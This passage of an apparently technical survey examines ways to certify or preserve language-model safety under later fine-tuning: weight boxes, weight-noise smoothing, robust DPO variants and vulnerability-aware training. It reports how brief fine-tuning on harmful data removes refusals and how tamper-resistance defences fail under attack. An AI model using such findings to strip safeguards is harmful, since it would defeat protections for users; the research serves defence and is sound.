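In the tool-use experiment, voting with 500 models took 150 seconds per answer on a single graphics card, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running all 500 in parallel would restore the speed, given enough hardware. Training only the last three layers made answers about six times faster, but the median number of examples an adversary had to alter fell from 249 to 163, and accuracy fell from 67% to 54%, compared with 40% without any fine-tuning.

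The share of data that voting can certify is also limited. If each shard holds $m$ examples, the adversary needs to change one example in at most about half of the shards, so the certified share stays below $1/(2m)$. With 100 examples per shard, as in the tool-use experiment, this limit is 0.5%, however large the data set. Our company's 5,000 dialogues would make 50 such shards, and the certificate could cover at most 24 changed dialogues. Covering 5% of the data would require each model to learn customer support from fewer than ten dialogues.

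## Certifying a region of allowed weights

For the weight claim (c), the developer certifies a region of weights around the tested model and then keeps the weights inside it through every later update, so there is no need to trace how the data affects the weights during training.

Researchers have computed such certificates for two shapes of region. A box gives each weight its own allowed range. A ball limits the total length of the update, and its certificate applies only to a model with random noise added to its weights.

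### Growing a box around the tested model

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk et al., 2022) used boxes to stop image classifiers from forgetting old tasks. Its method, InterContiNet, starts with a large box, shrinks it until even the worst classifier inside is good enough, and then trains on each new task within the previous task's box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead train the model normally and then grow a box around the finished weights. They define a locally invariant domain as any connected region that contains those weights and meets a specification at every point. The finished weights alone would qualify, so they aim to find a large region.

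The specification is a score and a limit on it. In the paper's experiments, the score is one minus the accuracy on the first task. Our company would use the unsafe rate, perhaps with a limit of 5% for a model whose current rate is 2%. A higher limit permits a larger box of allowed weights.

To check a box, they pass each test example through the network using ranges instead of single numbers, a technique called interval bound propagation. If a weight lies within $\rho$ of $w$ and its input lies within $r$ of $z$, their product lies within

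$$|w|\,r+\rho\,|z|+\rho\,r$$

of $wz$. Adding up these ranges gives the range of a neuron's output. If the activation function never decreases, one can simply apply it to both ends of the range. In the last layer every class has a range of possible scores, and the proof assumes the lowest score for the correct class and the highest for all the others. If the correct class still wins, every model in the box classifies that example correctly. The calculation costs at most four times as much as an ordinary pass through the network.

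*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) supports a claim about data by applying the same calculation to the set of weights that training could have reached if a limited number of examples had been different.

The calculation treats each example separately, which makes the result pessimistic. Suppose a classifier has one weight, and the box allows any value between −1 and 1. The classifier gets example A right only if the weight is above −0.5, and example B right only if the weight is below 0.5. The box contains a weight that fails on A and another that fails on B, so the certified accuracy is 0%. But no single weight fails on both, so the true worst-case accuracy is 50%.

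The search for a large box maximises

$$|T|+\lambda\Big(\delta-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_{\text{IBP}}(T,x_i,y_i)\Big),$$

where $|T|$ is the size of the box, $\delta$ is the limit and $\phi_{\text{IBP}}$ is the worst score that interval propagation allows for each example. The price $\lambda$ rises while the box breaks the limit and falls while it has room to spare. This is called primal-dual optimization, because the algorithm adjusts the box and the price in turn. The search needs a score that changes smoothly, so it uses the probability of the correct class. Afterwards, the algorithm computes the certificate from the actual accuracy.

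Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that the boxes with the most room for a new task appeared early in the search, before the largest ones. Later, the search mostly widened the ranges of weights that hardly affect the output and left the decisive weights almost no room to change. The researchers therefore save a box every few iterations, so that the next training run can use whichever one gives the lowest loss on the new data.

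The Hoeffding correction for sampling error still applies, and it grows when several boxes are saved. The settings in the handwritten-digit experiments allow up to ten boxes. If the company wanted 95% confidence in all ten together, it could certify each at 99.5%, which would raise the correction for 330 prompts from 6.7 to 9.0 percentage points. The company would still have to draw these prompts after fixing the boxes. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for held-out data, but their pseudocode passes the same sample to both the training step and the box search.

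The limit is easy to enforce. After each training step, the developer moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest end of that range. For example, if a weight must stay between 0.45 and 0.52 and a step takes it to 0.60, the developer resets it to 0.52. This projection works with any training method. If a model has to meet several specifications, the developer can keep its weights within the overlap of the boxes certified for each one.

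### How much the boxed models could learn

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on Split-MNIST, which divides the ten handwritten digits into five pairs that a model learns one after another. They used a small network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer. When the model was given the pair each test image came from, every method stayed accurate on the earlier pairs. When the model had to choose among all the digits seen so far, accuracy fell with each new pair for every method, and the boxed model was competitive with the uncertified ones. InterContiNet's boxes tended to shrink until the weights could hardly change.

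Training on two pairs took 43 seconds with the new method, including 13 to find the box, compared with 70 seconds for InterContiNet and 16 for ordinary training.

A separate experiment shows how restrictive a box can be. The model learned the first pair of digits, trained inside a box, and was then tested for accuracy on the second pair.

| How the box was chosen | Weights frozen | Accuracy on the second pair |
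|---|---|---|
| Largest box, no other preference | none in advance | 20% |
| Weights important for the first pair frozen | 5% | 39% |
| Room reserved for weights important for the second pair | 82.5% | 73% |
| Room reserved for weights important for the second pair | 95% | 5–7% |

Random guessing among the four digits seen so far would give 25%, so the plain box left the model unable to learn the new pair. Reserving room for the right weights helped greatly but required a small sample of the second task in advance. Results also varied widely, with standard deviations of 15 to 18 points for the 73% result.

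Our company can use last quarter's dialogues as such a sample, since they show roughly what the support bot will learn from next quarter's. The similarity between the two data sets affects how well the bot can learn, but the safety limit holds however different they are. The company also keeps its safety prompts, so it can grow a new box around the latest weights every quarter. In the hardest setting on Split-MNIST, recomputing the box with 15,000 saved examples from earlier tasks gave better results than A-GEM, an uncertified method that also reuses old data.

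For Split-CIFAR, a similar test with small colour photographs, they trained a ResNet18 image network on the first task, then froze most of it and certified only the classifier at the end. They also certified only a final linear layer in their experiments with language models. Five commercial and open models turned comments into embeddings, which the layer classified as hateful or not. They trained this layer on the Jigsaw collection of online comments, grew a box around its weights, and then updated the layer on five other hate-speech collections. In a similar experiment, they trained on the sentiment of English reviews and then updated on other languages.

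In both language experiments, the certificates guaranteed more than trivial accuracy on the original task, and actual accuracy stayed above the guaranteed level after the layers were updated. The published graphs show both accuracies, but the text doesn't give the numbers. Keeping the weights in the box sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on the new task.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe these results as the first evidence that such guarantees can work in real systems built on language models. That is fair for the classifiers they tested, but they froze the language models themselves, so the experiments provide no evidence about fine-tuning a chat model's own weights. A linear layer is also the easiest case for interval propagation, because the range computed for each example is exact and the only remaining error comes from averaging.

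### Why the ranges widen with depth

With more layers, the computed ranges become much wider than the true ones. The formula for a product contains $|w|\,r$, so every layer multiplies the width of the incoming ranges by the absolute values of its weights. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) gives the corresponding rule for changed inputs, where a first layer with weights $W$ turns a box of size $\epsilon$ into one of size $|W|\,\epsilon$.

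In a layer where each neuron has 1,000 inputs and random weights with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{1000}$, about 0.03, an ordinary signal keeps roughly the same size because positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. In the interval calculation nothing cancels, so the width grows by a factor of about 25. An uncertainty of 0.001 becomes about 16 after three such layers, and ten layers multiply it by about $10^{14}$.

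Changes to early weights pass through the most layers, so the search has to give those weights extremely narrow ranges. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect the early layers of a deep network to end up effectively frozen, with most of the allowed change in the last few layers. They take InterContiNet's published learning rates, which range from 1,000 down to $10^{-20}$, as a sign of the same difficulty. Sosnin and colleagues trace much of the looseness in the bounds to the assumption that every weight can take its worst value independently of the others. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' theory also allows slanted regions called zonotopes, which can link weights to one another, but their experiments use boxes.

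A chat model is harder to certify because the certificate has to cover whole answers rather than class labels. The company could record a safe answer and check, at each position, that the chosen token's lowest possible score exceeds the highest possible score of every other token. If the check passes and the bot always picks the top-scoring token, every model in the box gives the same answer, so the judge's verdict stays the same. This test is stricter than necessary because it counts a reworded refusal as a failure.

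### Flat in most directions, steep in a few

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes a certificate that needs no calculation inside the network. It relies on the observation that chat models tolerate a surprising amount of random change to their weights.

They moved the weights of several models in random directions and repeated tests of general knowledge, maths, coding and refusals. Qwen2.5-7B's coding score was 0.88 with the original weights and 0.86 when each weight moved by about 0.002, but it fell to 0.45 at 0.005 and to zero at 0.006. Its safety score did not change up to 0.001. They call this shape a basin because it has a flat floor and steep sides. The 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 had no clear basin, while the 32-billion version's was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion version's.

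They then searched for the most damaging direction instead of a random one. Every score fell to its worst value at the smallest distance they tested. This fits the finding by Springer and colleagues that safety is sensitive to only a few directions, which a random move is very likely to miss.

Fine-tuning directions fall between these extremes. Along the direction from Qwen2.5-7B to a version its developer had trained further, the scores behaved much as they did in a random direction. The basin was narrower along the direction of a fine-tuning run on Alpaca. Along the direction given by ten training steps on harmful AdvBench examples, safety collapsed quickly while the other abilities remained.

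Results from Chen, Wei and colleagues suggest that harmless fine-tuning can do more damage than random noise that moves the weights equally far, although they conjecture that it does no more damage than noise. They trained a small GPT-2 model whose average prediction loss was 3.05. Random noise with a total length of about 56 raised the loss to 3.07, but fine-tuning on a collection of web text raised it to 3.51 after moving the weights by only about 0.56. The damage from noise may still help predict which models forget least, but it isn't an upper limit on the damage from fine-tuning.

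### A certificate from noise on the weights

The proof itself doesn't need the conjecture. It uses randomised smoothing, the idea behind adding noise to a prompt, but adds the noise to the weights. Before using the model, the company adds an independent Gaussian random number with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight. Let $p$ be the average share of safe answers over many such noisy copies of the original model. If fine-tuning then changes the weights by $\Delta$, the average for noisy copies of the new model is at least

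$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\Delta\|}{\sigma}\Big),$$

where $\|\Delta\|$ is the length of the update and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$.

Adding noise to a model's weights gives a distribution of models centred on those weights. The distributions around the old and new weights have the same shape, and their centres are $\|\Delta\|$ apart. In the worst case, a flat boundary perpendicular to the update separates the safe models from the unsafe ones, and the update moves the distribution towards the unsafe side. The formula gives the fraction of the distribution that remains on the safe side.

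Suppose $p$ is 99% and $\sigma$ is 0.01. The certified unsafe rate is then at most 9% for an update of length 0.01, 37% for length 0.02, and 99.6% for length 0.05.

These lengths are tiny compared with the noise. In a model with 7 billion weights, noise with $\sigma=0.01$ has a total length of about 840, but it is spread over 7 billion directions, so its typical size in any one direction, including that of the update, is only 0.01. The model can therefore tolerate random noise of length 840 even though the certificate gives almost no protection against a chosen move of length 0.05.

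For Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench, Chen, Wei and colleagues use 100,000 samples to certify with 99% confidence that $p$ is at least 0.9 at $\sigma=0.003$. (One appendix gives $\sigma=0.03$, probably by mistake, since the main text and the comparison with real updates use 0.003.) They report that the guaranteed region covers updates up to length 0.01. With these values, however, an update of that length is guaranteed to leave only 2% of answers safe, and a guarantee of 50% requires an update shorter than 0.004.

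More testing would not help much. If all 100,000 sampled answers had been safe, the same confidence level would give a $p$ of about 99.995%, and the longest update that still guarantees 90% safe answers would be about 0.0078.

### How far fine-tuning moves the weights

Chen, Wei and colleagues also measured the length of real updates to Qwen2.5-7B. The last column below, calculated from the formula, gives the noise level at which 99% of the model's answers would have to stay safe to guarantee 90% safe answers after the update.

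| Update | Length | Length divided by $\sigma=0.003$ | $\sigma$ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, learning rate $10^{-6}$ | 0.071 | 24 | 0.07 |
| Alpaca, learning rate $3\times10^{-6}$ | 0.25 | 83 | 0.24 |
| Alpaca, learning rate $10^{-5}$ | 3.14 | 1,047 | 3.0 |
| The developer's further-trained version | 152 | 50,687 | 146 |

The certificate at $\sigma=0.003$ is vacuous for every update in the table. Adding enough noise to cover even the gentler Alpaca run would make the model unusable, since it had already lost its coding ability at $\sigma=0.006$.

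A radius of 0.01 is too small to cover even a routine change of number format. If all 7 billion weights moved equally, each could move by only 0.00000012. Rounding a weight of about 0.02 to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changes it by up to 0.00006. Across 7 billion such weights, rounding moves the weight vector a distance of about 3.

Chen, Wei and colleagues note that common fine-tuning runs stay well within the basin, whose noise has a total length of about 251. This gives little reassurance, because the shortest update in the table comes from harmful data. They acknowledge that the guaranteed region is a lower bound for the worst direction, and that today's models are too small for it to contain useful updates. They expect the region to grow with model size. If its width doubled each time model size grew by the same factor as from 7 to 32 billion parameters, it would reach 0.24 at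 about 100 trillion parameters. This is a very rough extrapolation from two sizes, and larger models might also need shorter updates.

Training can widen the basin too. Chen, Wei and colleagues trained GPT-2 with noise added to its weights at each step. With noise of 0.035 per weight at test time, its loss was 3.52, compared with 7.41 for the normally trained model.

### A limit that no proof can remove

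Experiments with harmful data show that part of the problem lies in the models themselves. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on harmful examples while penalising its distance from the original weights. Between step 60 and step 600, the distance barely changed, from 0.90 to 0.88, but the share of harmful answers rose from 8% to 73%. Learning ordinary tasks moved the weights farther, by more than 2.

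Any sound certificate for a ball of radius 0.9 around that model must therefore allow a harmful-answer rate of at least 73%. A ball large enough for ordinary learning would contain the same harmful model. The experiment added no noise to the models, but noise weak enough to leave the model working would probably not change this result much.

A box has the advantage that it can allow long moves in harmless directions while forbidding short ones in harmful directions. Another experiment by Lu and colleagues suggests that harmless directions are hard to find. They restricted each update to the product of one fixed random vector and one trainable vector, which rules out almost all possible changes to a layer. Training on harmful data still removed the model's refusals in every trial. A box that leaves many weights free might therefore contain unsafe models even if nobody intended it to.

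Lu and colleagues conclude that a defence should constrain what the model computes on harmful requests instead of how far its weights move. Their method penalises moving the last hidden state for eight harmful prompts away from its original value. With 10% harmful data in the training set, harmful answers averaged 5.7% across four tasks, compared with 70.7% without a defence, and task performance was unchanged. The penalty does not guarantee that the hidden state stays close to its original value, because training can still move it if that improves task performance enough.

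### Choosing between a box and a ball

| | Box | Ball with weight noise |
|---|---|---|
| What the limit covers | every model in the box | the average over noisy copies of each model in the ball |
| What the proof requires | ranges for every layer | test results for noisy copies of the original model |
| Cost | up to four ordinary passes per example, plus the search for a box | 100,000 sampled answers in the published test |
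| Largest published case | small image networks, and linear layers on frozen embeddings | all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B |
| Room for learning | enough for some linear layers, very little for early layers of deep networks | far less than an ordinary fine-tuning run |
| How to enforce it | move each weight back into its range | shorten the update, then add noise before use |

The ball's certificate also leaves some risk from the choice of noise. A company would normally draw the noise once and use the resulting copy of the model for every customer. If the average unsafe rate over all copies is 1%, up to one copy in ten could have a rate of 10% or more. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that single copies usually scored close to the average, and a company could test its copy before release. Drawing new noise for each request would avoid the problem but would mean changing billions of weights every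 time.

Shortening an update to fit the ball removes most of what the model learned in fine-tuning. Cutting the gentler Alpaca run's update from 0.25 to 0.0078 would keep about 3% of the change. For a chat model, the box is probably the better starting point if the company is willing to freeze all but the last layer or two. It is an open question whether training only those layers can produce a useful support bot.

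When Chen, Wei and colleagues added noise with $\sigma=0.01$ to Qwen2.5-7B, the resulting models still refused a request to hack a government database, but in different words. A test that requires identical tokens would have rejected those models, while the noise method only needs a judge's verdict on each answer.

### Who keeps the weights inside the region

A provider that runs fine-tuning for its customers can enforce either region itself. It no longer has to refuse data sets that lie too far from a reference, because it can train on any data set and correct the weights. A customer who submits harmful data gets a model that satisfies the certificate but may have learned very little.

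When a customer trains its own copy, somebody else has to check the result. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) offers a way to do this without revealing the weights. The customer produces a cryptographic proof that its update is within a stated length, has low rank, or changes only a few weights. For GPT-2, producing the proof took about 6 minutes on one processor core, and checking it took 10.5 milliseconds. The proof is 1.7 megabytes, compared with 216 megabytes for the weights. It certifies how the weights changed, not how the model behaves, so a regulator would still need a separate certificate that the region of allowed weights is safe.

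Such a proof works only if the customer has a reason to provide one, and people who fine-tune publicly released weights usually don't. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) defines a guarantee better suited to this case, a proven minimum number of training updates an attacker needs to reach a given loss on harmful data. It argues that removing harmful information from the weights can't guarantee such a minimum without further assumptions about the attacker's training. A certified ball can't guarantee one without such assumptions either, because an attacker with a high enough learning rate can leave the ball in a single step.

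Results for uncertified defences are also discouraging. Earlier work cited by Hossain and colleagues observed that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training steps, but the best defences last only several hundred when other researchers attack them.

A publisher can still choose which weights to release. In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) compare a model's weights before and after safety training, find the few directions in which they changed most, and push the weights further in those directions. This moves the model to a flatter region, where small changes do less harm. On a version of Llama-2-7B that they had safety-trained, the method cut attack success from 52% to 7% after fine-tuning on Dolly, and from 63% to 9% after fine-tuning on openly harmful data. It lowered accuracy on school maths problems, after training on them, by only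 0.6 points. The method gives no proven limit on the harm fine-tuning can do, and after training on examples that teach absolute obedience, 42.3% of attacks still succeeded.

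## Training with a distributionally robust objective

A developer can also try to make the model more robust by training it to minimize the worst-case loss over an ambiguity set instead of the average loss on the available data. If training solved that problem exactly, the minimum would certify a bound on the training loss for every distribution in the set. Nobody can do this for a language model, so published methods solve an easier problem and give up some or all of the guarantee.

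### Preference data that may not match later users

Direct preference optimization (DPO) teaches a model which of two answers people prefer. Each example $z$ has a prompt $s$, a preferred answer $a^w$ and a rejected answer $a^l$. For each answer $a$, DPO compares the probability $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ under the model with the probability under a frozen reference copy. Let $g_\theta(a)$ be the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. DPO minimises the average of

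$$\ell(z;\theta)=\ln\Big(1+e^{-\beta\,[g_\theta(a^w)-g_\theta(a^l)]}\Big),$$

where $\beta$ is a setting, here between 0.01 and 0.1. The loss falls as the model makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones.

The people who label the data may not share the preferences of later users. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore minimise the worst average loss over a ball of radius $\rho$ around the collected data $P_n$:

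$$\min_\theta\ \max_{P:\ D(P,P_n)\le\rho}\ \mathbb E_{z\sim P}[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

Their Wasserstein DPO measures $D$ with the Wasserstein distance, and their KL-DPO uses the KL divergence.

Wasserstein DPO replaces the inner maximum with a penalty. Suppose an adversary moves each example $z_i$ by a small step $\delta_i$. The loss on that example changes by about $\nabla_z\ell(z_i;\theta)\cdot\delta_i$, and a $W_2$ ball limits the average squared step to $\rho^2$. The adversary does best by moving examples furthest where the gradient is steepest, which gives

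$$\text{worst case}\ \approx\ \frac1n\sum_i\ell(z_i;\theta)+\rho\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\|\nabla_z\ell(z_i;\theta)\|^2}.$$

Xu and colleagues take this from an earlier theorem, in which the error is of order $1/n$ if the radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. But a certificate for a real shift in the data requires a radius that stays fixed as the sample grows.

The penalised loss is not an upper bound either. If the loss curves upwards, the penalised loss never exceeds the true worst case, because a straight-line approximation underestimates the curve. In the budget example from the section on fixed models, the unsafe probability is flat around every prompt and jumps further away, so a gradient penalty would add nothing to the reference rate of 1%. The worst case in a $W_2$ ball of radius 0.02 is 5%.

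The code departs further from the theory. The loss can't be differentiated with respect to words, so Xu and colleagues differentiate with respect to the vectors that represent them in the model's input. This covers small changes to the text but not a reversed preference, which is a discrete change. They also drop the square root to make training on small batches more stable, on the grounds that $\sqrt x<x$, but this holds only for $x$ above 1. If the average squared gradient is 0.01, their penalty is 0.01 where the formula gives 0.1.

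KL-DPO is simpler because, within a KL ball around a sample, the adversary can reweight existing examples but can't add new texts. The worst-case weight of example $i$ is proportional to $\exp(\ell_i/\tau)$, so a smaller $\tau$ makes training favour badly fitted examples more strongly. At $\tau=0.005$, a value used in the experiments, an example whose loss is 0.01 higher than another's counts about 7.4 times as much. Next quarter's dialogues would be new texts, so no KL ball around last quarter's would contain them.

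### What the theorem limits

Xu and colleagues prove their main theorem for log-linear models, which score an answer by a weighted sum of $d$ fixed features. Let $\theta_n$ be the weights that exactly minimise the robust loss on $n$ examples, and $\theta^*$ the weights that would minimise it with unlimited data. For Wasserstein DPO, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\theta_n-\theta^*\|^2\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{8K^2\ln(2/\delta)}{\gamma^2\lambda^2n}}.$$

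Here $K$ is the largest possible loss, $\gamma$ describes the curvature of the loss, and $\lambda$ is large if the data vary in every feature direction. The proof requires this variation for every distribution in the ball. The error in the weights shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for ordinary DPO.

The bound is high even in an easy case. Take $\beta=0.1$, weights of length at most 1, and $\lambda=1$, the highest value possible with four features. At 95% confidence, the bound exceeds the largest squared distance possible between two such sets of weights until $n$ passes about 266,000. More importantly, the theorem only compares two sets of weights and does not bound the loss at either of them.

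Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, found a gap in the proof. The proof shows how close the sample loss is to the true loss for weights fixed in advance, but then applies that result to weights chosen with the same sample. Their own proof covers all weights at once and gives a squared error of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the number of features $d$ now appears explicitly.

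They improve this to $d/n$, the rate of non-robust training, with a different loss. In each round, the current model $\pi_{\theta_t}$ writes two answers to every prompt and a reward model $r$ scores them. Training then minimises the worst case of

$$\Big(\frac1\eta\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^1\mid s)}{\pi_{\theta_t}(a^1\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^2\mid s)}{\pi_{\theta_t}(a^2\mid s)}\Big]-\big[r(s,a^1)-r(s,a^2)\big]\Big)^2,$$

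where $\eta$ sets how far the model may move in one round. The model learns how much better one answer is, not only which is better. For log-linear models the loss is quadratic in the weights, which makes the sharper analysis possible, and halving the error again takes only four times as much data. The result still needs varied data in every round and several technical conditions. The paper's introduction extends the faster rate to Wasserstein DPO and KL-DPO, but its conclusion only conjectures that DPO losses allow it.

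The faster rate means greater statistical efficiency. In practice, Sahu and Wells train with the same gradient penalty as Xu and colleagues, so their Wasserstein method is just as far from a true upper bound.

### How much robust preference training gained

Xu and colleagues first trained GPT-2 on preferences that weighted fear in the text at 90% and anger at 10%. As they shifted the test preferences towards anger, ordinary DPO got steadily worse while both robust versions stayed stable. They then trained Llama-3.2-1B on pairs of qualities such as truthfulness and complexity and scored it on five criteria, three of which they had not used in training. Both robust versions beat DPO on all five.

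The gains on public ability tests were uneven. For Llama-3.2-3B, the instruction-following score rose from 0.55 with DPO to 0.62 with Wasserstein DPO and 0.74 with KL-DPO. For Llama-3.1-8B, KL-DPO raised the instruction-following score from 0.62 to 0.75 and the maths score from 0.03 to 0.22, but lowered the multi-step reasoning score from 0.44 to 0.36. Xu and colleagues did not train the 8B model with Wasserstein DPO, which needs a second gradient computation at every step.

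Sahu and Wells trained on one collection of prompts and tested on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. A "win" means that training widened the model's preference for the answer people chose. REBEL is the non-robust version of their method.

| Training method | Wins, Llama 1B | Wins, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1% | 72.9% |
| Wasserstein DPO | 73.5% | 74.2% |
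| KL-DPO | 74.1% | 75.4% |
| REBEL | 73.8% | 75.0% |
| Wasserstein REBEL | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| KL-REBEL | 76.4% | 77.3% |

The Wasserstein versions gained 1.3 to 2.3 points over their non-robust counterparts, with reported margins of error of 1.2 to 1.6 points on each figure. The gains are consistent but small. They are also weak evidence about the company's problem, because neither group measured an unsafe rate or fine-tuned the robust models afterwards. Since $\rho$ was tuned, good results under a shift do not show that the shifted preferences lay inside the ball.

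### Safety examples that models forget first

In *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) consider a provider that safety-trains a model once and then lets customers fine-tune it. They test their model after such fine-tuning.

They first examined which parts of its safety training a model loses during fine-tuning. They safety-trained a model, fine-tuned it on ordinary data mixed with various shares of harmful examples, and repeatedly checked its answers to the prompts from its safety training. Some prompts never drew a harmful answer, while others repeatedly did, and these vulnerable prompts were largely the same whatever the task or the share of harmful data. Because they were a minority, ordinary safety training gives them little weight when it minimises the average loss over all prompts.

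Their method has two stages. A trial run on Alpaca with 10% harmful data sorts the safety examples into a vulnerable and an invulnerable group. The provider then repeats the safety training with the objective

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{i}\ \big[(1-\lambda)\,\ell_i(\theta)+\lambda\,\ell_i(\theta+\epsilon_i)\big],$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on group $i$ and $\epsilon_i$ is a step of fixed length in the direction that raises this loss fastest. The ambiguity set contains every mixture of the two groups, and the worst mixture simply consists of the worse group. During training, a sampler draws more often from whichever group has the higher loss. The weight $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1, so the model learns to refuse first and to keep refusing under changed weights later.

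They tested a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuning all its weights for five passes over at most 1,000 examples. For 1,000 harmful instructions, the table gives the share of answers that a moderation model marked as harmful.

| Later fine-tuning data | Ordinary safety training | Best competing defence | Vulnerability-Aware Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment, no harmful data | 23.1% | 14.5% | 12.4% |
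| Film-review sentiment, 10% harmful | 32.9% | 25.9% | 20.0% |
| Film-review sentiment, 20% harmful | 38.8% | 30.3% | 25.3% |
| School maths, 10% harmful | 41.6% | 34.7% | 31.1% |
| General instructions, 10% harmful | 30.5% | 32.5% | 27.1% |
| Average of four tasks, 10% harmful | 34.5% | 31.3% | 24.8% |

Accuracy on the customers' tasks did not fall, and robust safety training took about 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary safety training. The groups found with Llama also worked for Qwen2.5-7B, where the harmful share fell from 33.1% to 22.1%.

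About half of the improvement came from the groups. On sentiment data with 10% harmful examples, the baseline gave 32.9%, the method without groups gave 26.4%, and the full method gave 20.0%. Training only on the vulnerable group gave 29.3%, so the method needs both groups.

This is useful progress, but Chen, Han and colleagues offer no proof and acknowledge that the method does not fully prevent the loss of safety. Their ambiguity set contains mixtures of safety examples, not the customers' data sets. The perturbation $\epsilon_i$ represents the effect of those data sets on the weights, but real fine-tuning may move the weights further or in another direction.

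### Protecting the weights that matter most for safety

Changing every weight during robust training may restrict the model more than necessary, since safety seems to depend on only a few directions. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) concentrate on those directions in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*. They train a linear probe on the model's last layer to tell safe from unsafe answers, then rank the model's neurons by how closely each one's output aligns with the probe's direction. In their measurements, fewer than 0.5% of the neurons accounted for over 80% of the rise in the worst-case loss.

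Their method, ShaPO, takes the top 1% as a safety-critical set $S$ and minimises

$$\max_{\|\epsilon_S\|\le\rho}\ \mathcal L(\theta+\epsilon_S),$$

where $\mathcal L$ is a preference loss and $\epsilon_S$ may change only the weights in $S$. To approximate the maximum, ShaPO takes a single step of length $\rho$ along the gradient, measures the loss there, and updates the model to lower it.

The headline results look dramatic. For Llama-3-8B, the average attack success on four safety benchmarks outside the training data was 22.9% with DPO and 1.4% with the version of ShaPO that needs no reward model. But Dr. DPO, an earlier distributionally robust method for noisy preference labels, had already reached 2.1%. A separate comparison isolates the new part by adding it to plain DPO:

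| Weights perturbed in training | Attack success, first judge | Attack success, second judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain DPO) | 28.8% | 16.9% |
| Random neurons | 28.6% | 16.9% |
| All | 26.8% | 15.1% |
| Safety-critical neurons | 26.3% | 14.1% |

The selective perturbation gained 2.5 to 2.8 points, and carefully choosing which neurons to perturb gained at most one point over perturbing everything. On test data similar to the training data, the first judge's figure rose slightly, from 26.6% to 27.3%.

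Yang and colleagues also derive a rough radius within which changed weights should stay safe:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(c-\mathcal L(\theta))}{\lambda_{\max}}},$$

where $c$ is the highest acceptable loss and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature in the safety-critical directions. They measured curvatures of 15.0 for DPO, 9.5 for Dr. DPO and 6.2 for ShaPO. At equal loss, the last step widens the radius by about 23%. The formula ignores changes outside $S$ and assumes that the curvature at one point describes the whole region, so it does not prove the weight claim (c). The main experiments covered unfamiliar prompts and wrong labels, but not further fine-tuning.

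### From a lower loss to a proved limit

All these methods minimise a loss that is a proxy for safety, and a model can have a low loss but still give unsafe answers often. Suppose the reference model is 1,000 times as likely to give a particular unsafe answer as the safe one, and DPO reduces this ratio to 10. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss on that pair falls from 0.69 to 0.49, yet the model is still more likely to give the unsafe answer. The pair also provides no information about the many other unsafe answers the model could give.

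Estimating the inner maximum adds another error. Chen, Han and colleagues and Yang and colleagues each estimate it with one gradient step, which gives the loss at one nearby setting of the weights. The worst-case loss is at least that high and may be far higher. Interval propagation gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so its results count as proofs.

The Wasserstein and KL balls cover preference data for the current training run, not later fine-tuning, so the guarantee from even an exact solution would no longer hold once a customer trains the model again. Robustness to changed weights is closer to what the company needs, but it helps only if the later weights stay within the tested distance, and none of the methods enforces this.

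A model can also be robust on its training examples and much less so on new ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 with an existing Wasserstein method. Its accuracy on attacked test images peaked at 53.2% and fell to 46.6% by the end of training, a pattern called robust overfitting. To reduce this, Liu and colleagues enlarged the Wasserstein ball with a KL term for sampling error, which raised final accuracy under attack to 48.6% but lowered the peak to 52.0%.

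They also prove something that resembles a certificate. For every setting of the weights at once, the true expected loss is at most the worst-case loss over the enlarged set, with probability at least

$$1-e^{-\gamma n}\Big(\frac4\delta\Big)^m.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the KL allowance and $m$ is the number of balls of radius $\delta$ needed to cover the space of inputs. With their default $\gamma$ of 0.1, a Wasserstein radius of 8/255, pixel values between 0 and 1 and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, this probability is positive only if $m$ is below about 900. Liu and colleagues argue that $m$ is manageable because such images vary in only about 26 independent ways, but even two balls per dimension would make $m$ equal to $2^{26}$, or about 67 million. The theorem also requires the exact worst-case loss, which their training algorithm only approximates.

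Robust overfitting gives the company a reason to keep a separate set of harmful prompts and stop training when the unsafe rate on that set starts to rise. Any certificate would then need a third set that was not used for training or for deciding when to stop.

### Robust training before certification

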